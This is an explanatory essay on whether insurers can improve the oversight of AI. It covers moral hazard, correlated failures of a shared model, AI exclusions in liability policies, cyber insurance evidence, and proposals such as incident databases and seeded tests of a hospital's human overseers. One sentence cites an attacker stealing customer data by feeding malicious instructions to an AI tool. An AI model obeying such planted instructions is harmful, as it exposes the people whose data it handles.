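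Insurers have done similar work before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that US car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. After employers became legally liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers employed inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Technology also improved in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the decline insurers caused. Trout works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but completed the research before joining.

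### Why it often fails

Insurance can make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In an earlier example, a night overseer cost a hospital $23,000 a month and prevented $37,000 of harm. If insurance covered 90% of that harm, the overseer would save the hospital only $3,700 a month. The hospital would have no financial reason to employ one unless the insurer noticed whether it had an overseer and adjusted the premium. The insurer could instead make the hospital pay more of each loss, but then the hospital would have less insurance.

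Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make their clients safer. If one insurer spends $100,000 testing and training the hospital's overseers, a rival that spent nothing can offer the now safer hospital a lower price at renewal.

Insurers also have few relevant losses to learn from. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND searched public records for their September 2026 report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. They examined 249 lawsuits over generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content), and 150 of these concerned intellectual property or the training of models, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes (convincing fake pictures, voices or videos of real people). An underwriter can't use these records to estimate how often a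 hospital's AI disconnects the wrong scanner.

A lack of past losses doesn't make pricing impossible. Trout points out that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Testing an AI or its overseer is also much cheaper than testing a reactor, but insurers would have to start asking for overseers' test results.

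Without those results, an insurer may attract the riskiest customers. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious AI incidents tended to show more interest in AI insurance. If an insurer can't tell careful hospitals from careless ones and charges them all the same price, the careful ones have the most reason to leave.

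Insurers can also reduce what they pay without making anyone safer. According to Trout, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer after some cyberattacks, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. If this happened after a wrong isolation, the hospital might never learn that its overseers couldn't open the maintenance schedule.

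### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when customers' losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $5 million AI loss. The insurer expects ten losses a year, costing $50 million. If the losses are independent, there will be more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $100 million a year in premiums would almost always cover the claims.

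Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals use the same AI model, and the only danger is a faulty update that would harm all of them at once. If the chance of such an update is 1% a year, the average annual loss is still $50 million, but it comes as a single loss of $5 billion about once a century. A year's premiums of $100 million would cover only 2% of that loss.

Real risks fall between these extremes. RAND's report warns about dependence on common models and about attacks that exploit the same weakness in many AI systems. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed how far one faulty security update can spread. Estimates of the insured losses range from $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Trout, and insurers absorbed the losses without raising prices much.

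Human oversight could make hospitals' losses less linked. An overseer who checks the maintenance schedule might notice that the updated AI is wrong, but overseers who rely on the AI's summary could all approve the same mistake. An insurer with many customers using the same model therefore has a particular reason to ask where overseers get their information.

### What RAND found in the market

Romanosky and Robinson found that some insurers explicitly exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. An insurer can exclude AI from one type of policy and cover it in another. RAND found the exclusions in documents that insurers had filed with state regulators. It identified the insurers in the largest group by elimination, so the evidence about them is less direct.

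A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses involving it. This silent cover can be worth a lot of money, but the customer may have to sue to get it. In 2017 the NotPetya malware damaged computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A hospital with silent AI cover could face a similar wait.

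Coverage for AI losses varies widely between insurers. AXA XL's endorsement, for example, is for firms that develop their own AI applications, so it would not cover a hospital that bought its isolation software. Munich Re insures both developers and deployers against poor performance by an AI model.

### Which clauses could reach a security failure?

In January 2026 Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but Hinton notes that RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the exclusions.

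Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes all three exclusions. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" from a firm's general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a firm's products and completed work, so it matters more to the provider than to the hospital. In standard policies, personal and advertising injury includes false arrest and wrongful detention, which a shopper might allege after a false face match.

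The effect of these exclusions depends on what counts as generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the wording covers a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A language model that writes reasons for isolating a computer clearly fits. Face-matching software produces a score and an alert. An insurer might call the alert a response, but the customer could argue that this reading would make nearly all software with a trained model "generative".

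The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The exclusion's definition of AI, reproduced by the law firm Jones Day (2026), includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would easily cover gun detection and face matching.

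Berkley wrote the exclusion for liability policies that cover company directors, professional firms and managers of employee benefit plans. A patient injured by a wrong isolation would probably claim against the monitoring firm that employs the overseer. If that firm's professional liability policy contained Berkley's exclusion, the firm could lose its cover for the claim. The exclusion also applies to failures in a firm's AI policies and staff training, so the firm could not avoid it by blaming the overseer's poor training.

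The cyber insurer Coalition, by contrast, announced an endorsement in March 2024 that extended its definition of a security failure to include one caused by AI technology. The endorsement also covered payments that criminals obtain by using a deepfake to imitate somebody (Coalition, 2024). Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* includes the example of an attacker who steals customer data by feeding malicious instructions to an AI tool.

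| Clause | Missed attack followed by ransomware | Wrong isolation that injures a patient | Wrongful detention after a false face match or gun alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk's CG 40 47 (general liability) | Could exclude an injured patient's claim if the AI is a language model | Could exclude the claim if the AI is a language model | Could apply if a court treats the alert as a "response" |
| Berkley's exclusion (directors' and professional liability) | Could exclude claims against the monitoring firm or the hospital's directors | Could exclude the same claims, including claims about poor training | Could exclude claims against a security contractor or a company's directors |
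| Coalition's endorsement (cyber) | Could help if the insurer disputes that an AI failure counts as a security failure | Probably no help, because nobody breached the network | Probably no help, for the same reason |

The table assumes that each policy would otherwise cover the claim. A hospital's medical liability policy, which might contain none of these clauses, could also cover the injured patient's claim.

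### Withdrawal or a new market?

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal". It cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. According to CSIS, insurers in the past eventually told customers which precautions would qualify them for cover. An AI exclusion sets no such conditions. If the hospital's policy excludes all AI losses, the insurer will refuse the claim whether an excellent overseer approved the isolation or nobody did.

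But insurers that have permission to exclude AI losses may not do so. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects exclusions to spread quickly but points out that broad ones could make policies harder to sell.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already provide "silent" cover for AI losses, without mentioning AI, and a few insurers have begun to cover these losses explicitly. Cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

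Recent products support this view. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. But specialist policies still cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

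Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the amount of cover, insurers would not necessarily improve oversight. A hospital could buy generous AI insurance from a company that never asks who works at night.

### Did cyber insurance make firms more secure?

The most useful study would compare breaches at similar firms with and without cyber insurance. Trout cites no such study, and it would be difficult to do. Suppose insurance reduced a hospital's annual risk of a breach from 5% to 4%. Researchers would expect 40 breaches in a year among 1,000 insured hospitals and 50 among 1,000 uninsured ones, but chance alone typically shifts the difference by about nine. They would need about 3,500 hospitals in each group for the expected difference to be twice the typical shift from chance.

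They would also have to allow for careful hospitals being more likely to buy insurance. In a study of US car insurance, for example, some drivers let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring began. Simply comparing them with everyone else would have overstated the effect of monitoring.

Trout's main evidence from cyber insurance is the loss ratio, or claims paid as a share of premiums earned. NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet the US cyber insurance industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, down from previous years. Trout concludes that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. But Merck's claim, nearly half of the $3 billion, went to property insurers, so it would not appear in the cyber figure.

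A stable loss ratio doesn't show that customers have become safer. If 1,000 hospitals each pay $100,000 in premiums and 50 of them make $1 million claims, the ratio is 50%. If breaches double and the insurer doubles its premiums, the ratio is still 50%.

Researchers who have studied cyber insurers' behaviour are mostly critical of it. In a 2021 article, the legal scholars Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that insurers' growing use of data and AI had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on their behaviour. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 review of the history of cyber insurance that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, enforced their requirements inconsistently and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

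On the other side, Trout points out that cyber insurers now agree on requiring certain safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication. This shows that insurers can spread a security measure, at least one that is easy to verify, but it doesn't show how many breaches the measure prevented.

Evidence from pollution insurance is also mixed. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution did little to reduce it and sometimes made it worse, but insurance against rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seemed to prevent some of them.

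### When insurers have a reason to reduce harm

Trout uses evidence like this to work out when regulation by insurance succeeds. Firms must otherwise have too little reason to be careful, for example because they could not afford to compensate everyone they might harm. Insurers must also be able and willing to make those firms more careful. They try harder when they have a few large customers rather than many small ones, and when a single claim could bankrupt the insurer. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do better than general ones. Insurers do worse when technology changes quickly or criminals adapt to defences.

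AI-assisted security meets few of these conditions. Its customers include thousands of schools, shops and hospitals, and an insurer won't send an engineer to each one. Attackers adapt, and software updates can make last year's test results out of date. A specialist insurer for large hospital groups would be more likely to succeed than a general insurer that adds two AI questions to a shop's application form.

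Liability law also affects insurers' incentive to prevent harm. Trout favours clear and strict liability because insurers can then save money only by preventing harm, not by arguing about fault. Geistfeld warns that it also makes insurance more expensive. In the hospital example, an overseer who catches 80% of the mistakes still leaves $528,000 of harm a year. If patients must prove negligence and recover a quarter of that, the insurer pays $132,000, and preventing one more mistake saves it $27,500 on average. Under strict liability, it pays the full $528,000 and saves $110,000 for each mistake prevented. Strict liability therefore gives the insurer four times the financial incentive to improve oversight, but the insurer would have to charge the hospital about four times as much.

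### Bauer's model of a promise to pay

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, September 2026) gives a different reason to worry about exclusions. It models firms that sell human backup for AI, like the hospital's monitoring firm. As long as the AI is right, skilled and careless overseers produce the same results, so a client can't tell which kind a firm has.

The skilled firm can prove its ability by promising to pay if it fails, because a careless firm would lose too much money by making the same promise. The payment has to be larger than the loss, since the client won't always be able to prove a failure. If a failure costs $100,000 and the client can prove 60% of failures, the firm must promise about $167,000 for each proven one:

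$100,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $167,000

If the reviewer relies on the same AI model as the system under review, failures are harder to prove, so the firm must promise an even larger payment. But it can't credibly promise more than it and its insurer could pay, and a court may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss.

English courts can enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss if the payment is in proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they would count preserving human oversight as such an interest, but only where these promises actually separate skilled firms from careless ones. This makes expectations self-reinforcing. If clients expect courts to enforce up to four times the loss, the promises can show which firms are skilled, and courts then have an interest to protect. If clients expect courts to enforce only the actual loss, no promise is large enough to show this,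 so courts have no reason to allow more.

In Bauer's English example, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. If exclusions cut what firms can pay from five times the loss to 1.5 times, the promises stop working, and expectations fall below the tipping point within three periods of the model. They then fall to the actual loss and stay there, even after insurance returns. If the exclusions last only one period, expectations recover.

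Bauer verified the core of this argument in Lean, a proof-checking program, so the core follows from the assumptions. The assumptions themselves are less secure. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single judgment rejecting the idea would invalidate the model for that country. Bauer also chose the model's numbers based on legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from contract data.

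The link to the January 2026 exclusions is weaker still. Verisk wrote them for US policies, but the model predicts that US courts would never enforce more than the actual loss, so the exclusions would have no signal to destroy there. For them to matter in England, insurers there would need to adopt similar exclusions, probably in professional liability policies. A firm might also be able to avoid the limit on penalties by offering a lower fee when its overseers miss an error. Bauer accepts that the damage could not exceed the cost of rewriting contracts this way.

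The author also has a commercial interest. Bauer founded and runs Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a compliance consultancy, and has published a book for practitioners based partly on this research. Bauer discloses both in the paper.

Seeded tests weaken the model's premise that nobody can observe an overseer's ability, so the model is most relevant where nobody runs them. Bauer also cites a related result that matters more for insurance regulation. If an insurer doesn't monitor a firm, the firm's cover gives clients no information about its ability, however large the policy is.

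### Joining public rules to private insurance

Governments could require firms to buy insurance, as nearly every US state does for drivers. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends this for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some of the harm. A patient could then collect compensation even if the monitoring firm had little money.

But a government would have to decide whether to allow exclusions. If it allowed them, a hospital could meet the requirement with a policy that excluded the losses the law was meant to cover. If it didn't, insurers might refuse to sell the cover, and the requirement would amount to a ban on using the AI. Trout expects little from a broad requirement that applies to many firms, sets modest limits and permits many exclusions, because insurers would compete to sell cheap policies and wait to learn the risks from claims.

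Trout would instead require the few developers of the most advanced AI models to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. They would have to buy it from an independent insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. This could help if one model failed at 1,000 hospitals, but it would not lead anyone to inspect the night shift at an individual hospital.

Public reporting of losses would give all insurers better information. CSIS proposes a federal database modelled on the US aviation system, in which pilots report near misses in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. The proposal would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, although sceptical of insurers, also want regulators to require standardised incident data. To be useful for oversight, each report should state whether a person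 approved the action, how long they had to decide and what they could see.

CSIS thinks most AI incident reports would give attackers little help. That is less convincing for security systems, since intruders could avoid detection if they learned from a report that an AI dismisses alerts about a particular kind of login. The database could restrict such details to regulators and insurers until the provider fixes the fault.

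Governments could also give insurers access to audits. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot starting in July 2027. Taking part is voluntary, but a firm whose system passes can use the result as evidence in a lawsuit. CSIS supports this approach, though its research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. For the hospital, the most useful audit would include a seeded test of its overseers, because an insurer could learn their catch rate within a year instead of waiting decades for enough claims.

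Hospitals that expect a bad result are unlikely to volunteer for testing, so a regulator could require those whose AI can disconnect clinical machines to run a standard test and share the results with their insurers. Insurers would still decide how much a good result was worth. Of the three approaches, this one addresses oversight most directly, and loss reporting would help show whether the test predicts real harm. Compulsory insurance makes more sense once those two are in place, since otherwise insurers would have to price a safeguard they cannot measure.
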